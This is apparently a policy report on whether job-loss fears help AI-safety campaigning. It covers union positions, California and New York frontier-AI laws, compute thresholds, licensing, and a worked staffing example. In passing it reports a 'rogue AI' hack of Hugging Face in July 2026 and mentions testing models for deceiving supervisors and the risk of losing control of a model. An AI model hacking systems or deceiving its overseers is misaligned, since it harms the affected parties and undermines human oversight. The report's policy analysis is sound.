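| Jobs only | Jobs | Neutral |
| Catastrophe only | Neutral | Catastrophe |
| Jobs then catastrophe | Jobs | Catastrophe |

Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of reading about jobs on worry about catastrophe, because both read the same catastrophe warning in the same position and only one reads about jobs first. Comparing the jobs-then-catastrophe group with the control group would not isolate this effect, because the catastrophe passage alone might explain any difference. The jobs-only group tests a stronger claim, that worry about jobs spreads to catastrophe even without a catastrophe warning.

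To measure belief, researchers could ask whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, worded so that about half the control group says yes. Suppose 50% of the catastrophe-only group say yes and the jobs opening raises this to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group has to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

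The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Four groups would need about 6,240 people, fewer than either Hoes and Gilardi or Battiston and colleagues recruited. But the effect may be smaller than five points. The pessimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment raised support for intervention by 6.7 points, but that was on the speech's own subject, and the effect on a different subject could be smaller. To detect an effect of 2.5 points, researchers would need about 6,260 people per group.

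To measure policy support, researchers need a harder question than whether companies should install an off switch. If 86% of the control group already agree, a five-point gain means winning over more than a third of those who don't. Researchers could ask instead whether people would accept a licensing rule that delayed useful products. To measure attention, they would have to let participants stop reading after the first passage, as people can in real life, and still count those who stopped in their assigned groups. They should also ask again two months later, since the effects of Battiston and colleagues' speeches had faded by then.

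If the jobs-then-catastrophe group believed in catastrophic risk more than the catastrophe-only group, that would support Sherman's view. If the difference were within the margin of error, about 3.5 points either way with 1,560 people per group, the jobs opening would add little to belief, and its only use might be to reach people who would otherwise not listen. If the jobs opening lowered belief, campaigners who want people to fear catastrophe should begin with catastrophe. The jobs-only group might also support licensing more than the control group while being no more afraid of catastrophe. That would favour PauseAI US's way of recruiting, and campaigners could stop trying to change people's minds about extinction.

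The focus group results are a reason to add two groups to the test, one that reads about the Hugging Face incident before the catastrophe passage and one that reads about jobs, then the incident, then catastrophe. If both groups ended up equally worried about catastrophe, campaigners could drop jobs and open with the incident. They would have to run the test soon, because most of the people who were horrified in August were hearing the story for the first time, and more people hear it each month.

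## What do unions and creative workers want, and when have they backed AI safety laws?

Unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI and a share of the money it makes. Actors and writers want control over copies of their faces, voices and work, and payment when a company uses them. Preventing an AI catastrophe isn't a main demand of either group, but in 2024 several unions and more than a hundred Hollywood artists backed a California bill written to prevent one. PauseAI US hopes to recruit people who accept its policies without sharing its fears, and the support for the California bill gives some idea of how that works with organisations.

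### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had 63 member unions representing nearly 15 million workers when it launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025. The initiative has eight principles, which delegates to the federation's June 2026 convention repeated in *Resolution 7* (2026).

The first principle is stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates a contract with an employer for all the union's members who work there. The others are limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, training designed around workers, a voice for workers in AI research, transparency, good practice in government purchasing, and respect for civil rights and democracy.

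The AFL-CIO puts bargaining first because it regards bargaining as its best tool. Its president, Liz Shuler, told journalists at the National Press Club in April 2026 that forming a union was "the single most effective tool" against AI's encroachment on their work, according to the club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. But a contract binds only the employer that signs it, so nurses who use one to stop their hospital from letting software overrule them can't use it to stop a laboratory in another state from training a dangerous model.

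The federation also wants workers to "share in the economic gains that technology brings", which depends on technology producing those gains. Shuler describes her movement as "anti-greed" rather than anti-technology. In the same speech, she cited a bank's forecast that AI would displace 7% of American workers over the next few years, which she rounded up to 12 million people. She used the forecast to argue against "business as usual" rather than for a pause.

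Some of the language in the resolution's AI section would suit a safety campaigner, though the section doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or frontier models. The delegates resolved to stop billionaires from "recklessly unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies", and want working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. The word "whether" leaves room to refuse a technology altogether, but nearly all the specific demands that follow are about how employers and governments use AI.

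Shared vocabulary can make the two movements sound closer than they are. At the October launch, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity," which someone from the Center for AI Safety could also have said. But when Gonzalez, Shuler and other state leaders met in Sacramento the next year, the AFL-CIO used "existential" differently. *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* describes "existential risks that AI poses to workers", meaning lost or worse jobs, unsafe workplaces, and violations of privacy and civil rights. One of the California federation's main demands was a law to stop "robot bosses" from firing people without human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a version of it the year before.

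Safety campaigners have a good reason to want the AFL-CIO's support anyway. In April 2026 the federation had a pollster ask 1,164 registered voters whom they trusted on AI's threat to jobs. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports that 38% rated unions positively, compared with 17% for the Democratic Party, 10% for the Republicans and 6% for employers. Because the federation paid for the poll, it may well have chosen questions that favor unions. Still, 38% is more than the other three combined, and a group that most voters have never heard of can't easily earn that much trust alone.

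### Drivers and dockworkers

The Teamsters, a union of 1.3 million workers outside the AFL-CIO, want laws that require a person aboard self-driving vehicles. The union and its allies twice got California's legislature to pass a bill banning self-driving trucks without a human driver aboard, but Governor Newsom vetoed it both times. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, according to Mills Rodrigo (2025), *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters back a bill that would require a safety operator who can intervene during the ride. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* notes that this would effectively forbid driverless rides. Axios reported that Sean O'Brien, the union's president, has also asked the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis.

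Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, says the union accepts technology that improves work or creates jobs. It objects when companies simply want "to automate and eliminate labor costs" and don't share what they save.

The Teamsters argue that driverless vehicles endanger the public as well as jobs, and a driver who can take over from the machine is close to what safety campaigners mean by human control. But the union's members would want a rule requiring a driver even if the truck never needed help, to protect their jobs. Safety campaigners would have little reason to support the rule in that case. They would have far more reason to worry about an AI model in a laboratory that nobody could take control of the way a driver can with a truck.

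Dockworkers at East and Gulf Coast ports have used their contract to limit automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024, and the six-year contract its members ratified the following February keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. When Mills Rodrigo surveyed union positions in October 2025, the union had said almost nothing about AI as such. Its West Coast counterpart has condemned the use of AI to "surveil, discipline, and displace workers".

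The port contract shows that a union with enough leverage can make employers leave a machine unused. This may offer only limited encouragement to campaigners for a pause. The union has leverage because ships have to unload somewhere, and a few thousand people can close the place where they do it. The contract also restricts only the installation of machines at ports, so engineers elsewhere can keep improving them.

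### Consent, payment and control

The Writers Guild of America and SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television actors and other performers, both went on strike in 2023, and AI was one of the main disputes. Actors feared that studios would scan them once and reuse the copy indefinitely. Their contract requires studios to get performers' consent and pay them for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. The writers won rules on how studios may use AI on scripts.

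In May 2026 SAG-AFTRA reached another tentative agreement with the studios, this time without a strike. People's World, citing Variety, reports that the studios agreed not to use "synthetic characters", performers invented by AI, unless they bring "unique value to a production". That leaves studios a good deal of room, since a producer can probably find unique value in a synthetic performer.

Consent rules let actors refuse to be copied, or name a price, but they don't cover synthetic characters well. When a studio generates a new face, there may be nobody to ask, even though an actor still loses the part. Performers need a different rule to protect them from being replaced this way.

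SAG-AFTRA has pursued the same aims in law. In 2024 it helped draft three California bills on AI and performers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). One of them, AB 2602, requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica. A companion law, AB 1836, protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers, according to SAG-AFTRA. The union also joined a letter supporting AB 2013, a bill to make developers disclose information about their training data (Transparency Coalition, 2024). The AFL-CIO goes further in its 2026 resolution, objecting to companies training models on copyrighted work "without consent or compensation".

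None of this makes a dangerous model less likely. A company that paid every author and actor in its training data could build the same system. Payment could turn creative workers against a halt, since a novelist who gets a yearly cheque from an AI company would lose it if the company stopped. A strict consent rule might slow development by making data scarce, but only if enough people refused to sell.

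Performers also want a federal law protecting their likenesses. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, complains in remarks published by the union that state likeness laws form an "inconsistent patchwork". AI companies use the same argument when they ask Congress to override state AI laws, and most unions oppose such an override. Performers' and other unions' positions are compatible if federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed. The AFL-CIO supports the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against deepfakes, and also defends states' right to regulate AI.

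### California's SB 1047

The clearest case of labour backing a bill to prevent AI catastrophe is SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote and California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill, which was not about jobs, would have required developers of large AI models, and companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them.

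In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, which published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) when it failed. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit that had issued the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group. The third, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on people's incomes, so a group concerned with economic security was helping to lead the campaign from the start.

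The sponsors of SB 1047 counted five labour organisations among their supporters: SAG-AFTRA, the Service Employees International Union, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the list. The list doesn't show how much each union did for the bill, and adding a name takes little effort. The Iron Workers' support is surprising because their members help to build data centres, but the bill regulated what companies did with the computers inside and didn't restrict construction.

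SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom urging him to sign the bill, as did the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a group that works to elect women, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024).

On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published their own letter to the governor, as reported in Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*. A week earlier Newsom had signed the two replica bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. The artists wrote that they were "genuinely grateful" for those laws, but that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." By the end of the month the bill's sponsors counted more than 180 artists in support.

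So the artists warned of danger to the public after they had already received legal protections of their own. That makes their letter hard to dismiss as professional self-interest. It doesn't show that their worries about work grew into worries about catastrophe, because the signers may have had both all along.

Some individual artists combined the job-loss argument with direct warnings about catastrophic risk. The Daily Dot reported that the actor Mark Ruffalo said in an Instagram post that AI could aid "terrorist attacks", "steal jobs" and create deepfakes. He urged Newsom not to "bow to the billionaires", whom Sanders would later also cast as the villains. Of the three dangers Ruffalo named, SB 1047 dealt only with terrorist attacks.

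Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

Newsom also signed AB 2013, the training-data bill, along with the replica bills. Performers had won most of what they wanted for themselves, while the safety groups had lost their main bill. The coalition's weakness was that its demands came in separate bills, so Newsom could please SAG-AFTRA by signing the replica bills at its headquarters and then veto SB 1047 twelve days later.

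The veto doesn't seem to have damaged Newsom's relations with SAG-AFTRA for long. In October 2025 he signed another law on performers' likenesses, SB 683, and the union thanked him for acting "against AI abuse" (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*). A union has to keep working with a governor who can help its members. Safety campaigners who want a union to risk that relationship probably need to offer more than a good cause, such as a bill that includes both groups' demands.

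### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the defence of state laws

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a lighter law that Newsom signed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which also imposes safety duties on frontier developers.

The AFL-CIO made neither law part of its programme. Its 2026 resolution names bills it supports but mentions neither. The omission of SB 53 is odd, because that law protects whistleblowers, which is an ordinary union cause.

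National unions helped stop Congress from overriding either law. In 2025 Republicans proposed to bar states from enforcing their own AI regulations. The AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* called this "particularly reckless", and in June a long list of national unions joined the AFL-CIO (2025) in a letter to the Senate. The signers included unions of actors, nurses, electricians, iron workers, boilermakers and elevator constructors. The Teamsters separately called the proposal a "power grab by Big Tech". The Senate removed the proposal.

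Unions opposed the proposed federal ban on state AI laws for their own reasons. They were pursuing state bills to limit the use of AI to manage workers and to require human drivers in autonomous vehicles, and the ban would have made those bills pointless. It would also have covered state laws on frontier models, so the unions' opposition protected the safety movement's bills too. The two groups could work together without agreeing on what a state law should contain, as long as both wanted states to be able to pass one.

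The dispute resumed in June 2026, when two members of Congress released the Great American AI Act, a national framework that would override state laws. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the Association of Flight Attendants responded with a "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the industry "at the expense of American workers", according to the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*.

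Safety groups have also backed labour's demands, as SAG-AFTRA backed theirs in 2024. In 2026, the Economic Policy Institute published a letter titled *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*. Most signatories were unions, labour groups and civil-rights organisations, but they also included Encode AI, the youth group that sponsored SB 1047 under an earlier name, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safety rules. The letter covers discrimination, surveillance, privacy and economic security, but not the risk of losing control of AI.

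The letter asks for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", with states free to do more. This alliance would be hardest to hold together if Congress offered strong protections for workers in exchange for overriding state laws. Unions might reasonably accept, and the deal could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### On stage with Sanders

On 16 April 2026 the leaders of six labour organisations stood beside Sanders on Capitol Hill as he called for a moratorium on data centres, but not all of them joined that call in their own remarks.

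The AFT lists Shuler and its president, Randi Weingarten, along with the heads of the United Auto Workers, the National Education Association, the flight attendants' union and National Nurses United. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants came closest to Sanders's position, saying "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place." Shuler condemned the race to advance AI "at all costs" because it lacked protections for people. Weingarten wanted national rules so that unions wouldn't have to fight "contract by contract".

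Shawn Fain of the auto workers' union compared AI to NAFTA and its "false promises of shared prosperity", Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Fain wanted the working class to get its "fair share". The union had barely commented on AI when Mills Rodrigo surveyed union positions six months earlier. Fain has also pressed for a 32-hour week, which would make more sense if AI worked well than if Congress stopped it.

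According to the AFT's account of the event, change is coming regardless, and the open question is whether working people will be "at the table or on the menu". Sanders wanted to delay that change.

Unions disagree about Sanders's moratorium bill. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that National Nurses United, the flight attendants and the American Association of University Professors back it. Weingarten said over the summer that her union doesn't. At the AFL-CIO's June convention, Chrissy Lynch, president of its Massachusetts federation, was among the leaders who rejected the bill. She said "we can build data centers responsibly" and expected them to serve hospitals and universities, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*.

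Unions gave their strongest endorsement of a measure against catastrophe in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA signed alongside ControlAI, PauseAI and other safety groups. One clause repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. On paper, the unions have now endorsed something much stricter than SB 1047, which would have let companies keep building ever more capable models if they took precautions.

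But that clause is one of 33 principles. Others call for sharing AI's benefits broadly and for democratic support before AI transforms work, and a union could have signed because of those without thinking much about the rest. The AFL-CIO signature also came from its technology institute, and the federation's convention left superintelligence out of its resolution three months later. In September, when Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders's office quoted the two sponsors and named no union in support.

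Twelve days after that announcement, Shuler, Weingarten and Crabtree-Ireland all spoke at the Future of Life Institute conference where Sanders and Bannon appeared. This drew some criticism from the left. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused the union leaders of lending legitimacy to the far right, since Bannon and an organiser of the rally that preceded the 2021 attack on the Capitol spoke there too, though the site is hostile to union leaders in general. It also reported that the conference launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations to lobby state legislatures from January 2027, and a "freeze AI" campaign with a national walkout planned for 20 October. The state campaign looks like a better fit for unions than the freeze, since almost all their joint work with safety groups has been on state law.

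### Who gains from data centres

Construction workers have more to lose from a data-centre moratorium than anyone else in the labour movement. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026. That spending accounted for all of the month's growth in nonresidential construction. Without data centres, private nonresidential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier.

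Data centre construction has made a big difference to electricians, carpenters and plumbers, whose hourly pay can be high but whose work comes and goes. In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has gained many more hours for its members and taken on hundreds of new apprentices. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. The next month it announced a labour agreement for a campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Building unions have since been among the leading opponents of state moratoriums on data centres.

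Unions have split publicly over the argument. In August Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, wrote in the New York Times that people who want to keep using streaming, online banking and chatbots should support data centres. Tyler Turner, who leads the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian that labour should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. Both men's national unions had signed the letter to the Senate a year earlier.

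The building trades would have strong reasons to fight a moratorium even if they fully believed Amodei's warning. Union leaders answer to their current members, and electricians are already earning wages from data centres, while most of the job losses that office workers fear are still forecasts.

The AFL-CIO has dealt with the split by asking for conditions on data centres. In a resolution, it demands that American union labour build, operate and maintain them, and that their owners pay a fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs. Mills Rodrigo argues that by doing this the federation has given up the chance to turn local anger into a wider campaign against AI, at a time when seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area.

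Unions also have ties to the AI industry outside construction. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO formed a partnership with Microsoft to give workers a say in how the company develops AI and to train union members to use it. The AFT runs an AI training academy for teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are contributing $23 million over five years. The AFT has thus endorsed a ban on superintelligence while taking money from companies that might build it. These positions are compatible, because a teacher can use a chatbot to plan lessons and still think nobody should build a machine that outperforms all humans. But a union that depended on the money might hesitate to call for a halt.

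These divisions suggest that safety campaigners' allies will depend on the policy they choose. The Iron Workers could support SB 1047 because it put duties on developers without stopping construction. A moratorium on construction would lose their support, and a long pause on training more powerful models might too, if it led companies to cancel the data centres they had planned for that training. The nurses and flight attendants already back a moratorium, and they might see a safety law that only asked companies to publish plans as too weak to be worth much effort.

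### How the demands compare

| Group | Main demands | Overlap with safety campaigners | Points of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Bargaining over AI, limits on its use at work, a stronger safety net, a share of the gains | Opposes federal override of state laws; its Tech Institute signed the declaration against superintelligence | Wants union-built data centres; convention asked for no pause; works with Microsoft |
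| Building trades | Steady work and union labour on data centres | Several signed the 2025 letter defending state laws; Iron Workers backed SB 1047 | Oppose moratoriums; partnership with OpenAI |
| Teamsters | A human driver or safety operator in autonomous vehicles | Human control; state power to regulate | Would keep the driver even if the vehicle were safe without one |
| Dockworkers | Limits on port automation | Precedent for leaving a machine unused | Contracts don't reach AI developers |
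| AFT | National rules for AI, human teachers, training in AI | Signed the declaration; opposes federal override of state laws | No support for the data-centre moratorium; academy funded by AI companies |
| National Nurses United and flight attendants | Regulation before further expansion | Back the data-centre moratorium bill | May find lighter safety laws too weak |
| SAG-AFTRA and screenwriters | Consent, payment and control over likeness and work | SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 and signed the declaration | Lawmakers can meet their demands without any catastrophe law; payments could give them a stake in AI's growth |

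## Would compute thresholds or licensing protect jobs?

Compute thresholds would protect almost no jobs. The duties they trigger require AI developers to look for ways their models could cause mass harm, but employers could still replace staff with a model that passed every test. Licensing could protect some jobs, but only if officials refused or delayed models that employers would otherwise have bought.

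### What the laws require

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations (*Article 51*, AI Act Service Desk). The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it considers the model just as capable. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

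| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Company size | Any | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Publish safety protocols |
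| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Status | Duties apply since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought its duties were too broad and vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law and let the state's Department of Financial Services write and enforce detailed rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

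An employer who buys a model has no duties under these state laws. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers. The EU does regulate some employers, through the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses. Those rules cover software that makes decisions about workers, such as which applicants to interview or whom to dismiss. Software isn't classed as high-risk just because it does workers' jobs.

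These laws also cover a different kind of harm from layoffs. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If AI displaced 20,000 people who each earned $50,000, they would lose $1 billion in wages every year, but lost wages aren't property damage, and thousands of separate dismissals aren't a single incident. Legislators also exempted falls in share value, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the law, therefore, neither the failure of a company that AI drives out of business nor the resulting job losses count as a catastrophe.

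The EU's definition of systemic risk could more easily cover job loss. The annotated text of *Article 55* shows that it includes foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole", and a lawyer could argue that mass unemployment is one. But the developer would then have to "assess and mitigate" that risk, and it's hard to see what this would involve. Although a developer can train a model to refuse to design a pathogen, it can't easily train one to refuse routine work, such as writing invoices, that a clerk would otherwise have done.

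The state laws are far from covering employers' staffing decisions, since they can miss even the kind of event they were written for. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, didn't cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. While the bill was in the legislature, its supporters had accepted a narrower definition under which some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm.

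### One firm with 100 support staff

Suppose a firm pays 100 people a total of $5 million a year to answer customers' questions, and an AI system could do the work for $500,000. For each safety policy, we can ask how it would affect the manager's decision to keep the workers or replace them.

Before release, evaluators test whether they can get the model to help with a bioweapon, break into computers or deceive the people supervising it. A model that explains phone bills passes these tests, and the manager can buy it. She learns little from the testing about whether the model gets phone bills right, but it may still make her more willing to buy, because a cautious company may treat a government-backed safety test as general approval.

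Incident reporting applies after a model is released. If the model attacks someone's computers, its developer has to tell the authorities, who may demand changes. If a firm uses the model to replace 100 workers, no incident report is required, because dismissing staff is a normal business decision.

An emergency shutdown is more of a problem for the manager. In November 2026 Governor Newsom's administration recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A firm that had dismissed its whole support team could then have nobody to answer the phones. It might keep ten people as a precaution for $500,000 and still save $4 million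 a year. More likely, it would sign a contract with a second AI supplier.

Legal liability doesn't change her decision much either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of them concerns employment, although campaigners often quote Amodei's forecasts of job loss. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also says AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The support staff couldn't sue on that basis, because they lost their jobs to a product that worked. Mowshowitz, a commentator who wants much stricter rules than Amodei, thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems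 in practice, "leaving the economic and social impacts."

That leaves the price. Safety work costs money, and developers may pass the cost on. If it adds 0.2% to the price of the AI system, the firm pays $1,000 more:

$500,000 × 0.002 = $1,000.

The firm's annual saving falls from $4,500,000 to $4,499,000. The 0.2% is an assumption, but for a developer with $10 billion in revenue it would mean $20 million a year for compliance, enough to pay many evaluators. A smaller developer might have to raise its prices by more. Even a 10% increase would cost the firm only $50,000, the pay of one of the 100 people.

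The saving would disappear only if the price rose tenfold, to $5 million. If the firm kept 20 people for difficult calls, an eightfold rise would be enough, because the AI system would replace only the other 80, who are paid $4 million. Testing or reporting duties are unlikely to raise the price by nearly that much. If competition cut the price of AI by even a tenth each year, it would cancel the 0.2% increase in about a week.

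The added cost does matter when the AI system and the staff cost nearly the same. If the system had cost $4,995,000 instead, adding 0.2% would have made it slightly more expensive than the staff, and the firm would have kept them. Safety rules therefore save a few jobs in such cases, until AI systems get a little cheaper.

Licensing could raise prices more by reducing competition. If only one company had a licence for a model good enough to run the support desk, it could charge $4.5 million rather than $500,000, and the firm would still save $500,000 by dismissing everyone. The staff would lose their jobs as before, but $4 million of the saving would go to the AI company. A second firm that paid 80 people a total of $4 million for the same work would keep them rather than pay $4.5 million, unless the AI company offered it a discount. Licensing would therefore be an unreliable way to protect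 workers, since whether they kept their jobs would depend on how skilfully a monopolist set its prices.

### How thresholds age

A compute threshold also covers less over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models from different years that were never given the same test. Using this scale, the paper estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year.

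At that rate, the number of operations needed to reach a fixed capability after *t* years is

10^26 ÷ 6^t.

A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would drop below California's and New York's threshold almost at once, and below the EU's after about 15 months. At the older estimate of threefold a year in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it would take a little over two years to drop below the EU's. That paper also estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the sixfold estimate, that would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $13 million in a year and $1.6 million in two. By then companies well under the $500 million revenue line could afford it.

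Some of the best current models may already fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Those models appear not to be "frontier models" under California's law, though this depends on how Anthropic and the state count operations. California includes later rounds of training as well as the first. Public estimates of the computing used had usually been too high, so outsiders can be badly wrong about which models a threshold covers.

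For safety, the ageing of compute thresholds is a known defect that legislators can fix. The Commission has to update the EU's threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A threshold that always covers the newest, least understood models could still be useful if the older models it no longer covers have turned out to be safe.

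The models that drop out of a compute threshold's coverage may matter most for jobs. A firm that wants to automate its phone lines needs a cheap model that was impressive two years ago, not one that can do original mathematics. By the time the older model is cheap enough for thousands of ordinary employers, it may be far below every threshold. This is a problem for anyone who wants to tie job protections to those thresholds. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, partly does this, though a company can also qualify in other ways, such as by having more than 500 employees working on AI.

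Even an outright cap would weaken as training methods improved. Suppose governments banned all training above 10^26 operations, and the ban held. If methods became six times more efficient each year, a developer who stayed within the cap could after two years build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start. To stop capabilities from rising, governments would have to lower the cap sixfold every year. They might be able to lower it a little more slowly, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and a cap would leave them less computing power for those.

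### Keeping models off the market

Some safety policies would do much more for workers than a testing duty, because they would stop employers from getting the next model at all. Humans First's letter asked for officials to have the power to approve models before release, and officials with that power could also refuse to approve a model.

For the firm with 100 support staff, the effect would then depend on whether an AI system that can replace them is already on sale. If it is, refusing the next model would not protect their jobs. If only the next model could handle the calls, the staff would keep their jobs for as long as officials kept it off the market. A six-week delay would be worth about $577,000 in wages to the 100 of them, and a two-year delay $10 million. No published safety framework will secure them any of these wages.

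Models already on the market would continue to displace workers even during a long delay to new models. Many employers take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so much of the displacement from today's models is probably still to come. Developers and customers also build better software around existing models, which lets those models do work they couldn't do at release. Officials have no practical way to recall a model whose files are public.

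It also matters whether companies need a licence to train a model or only to release it. A release licence would protect jobs about as well as a training licence, since employers can't buy a model that hasn't been released. But with only a release licence, a company could still lose control of a model inside its own laboratory. Officials could prevent that if they controlled training as well. A worker and a safety campaigner could therefore both support "licensing" when only the campaigner needs it to cover training.

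Several recent proposals would slow development without requiring a licence. California's recommendations include the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect companies to reach that point as early as the summer of 2027. Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. Although nobody designed these caps to protect jobs, a cap might give workers more time than any other measure in this debate if self-improving AI would otherwise bring machines that can do most work within months rather than years.

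OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game it.

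A perplexity limit would probably be worse still at protecting jobs. After pretraining, developers put a model through reinforcement learning, where it learns to write code, solve problems and behave like an assistant, which is most of what an employer pays for. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which shows how much this can add. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss (0.902 to 0.904), from which perplexity is calculated, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, so it would have done very little for office workers.

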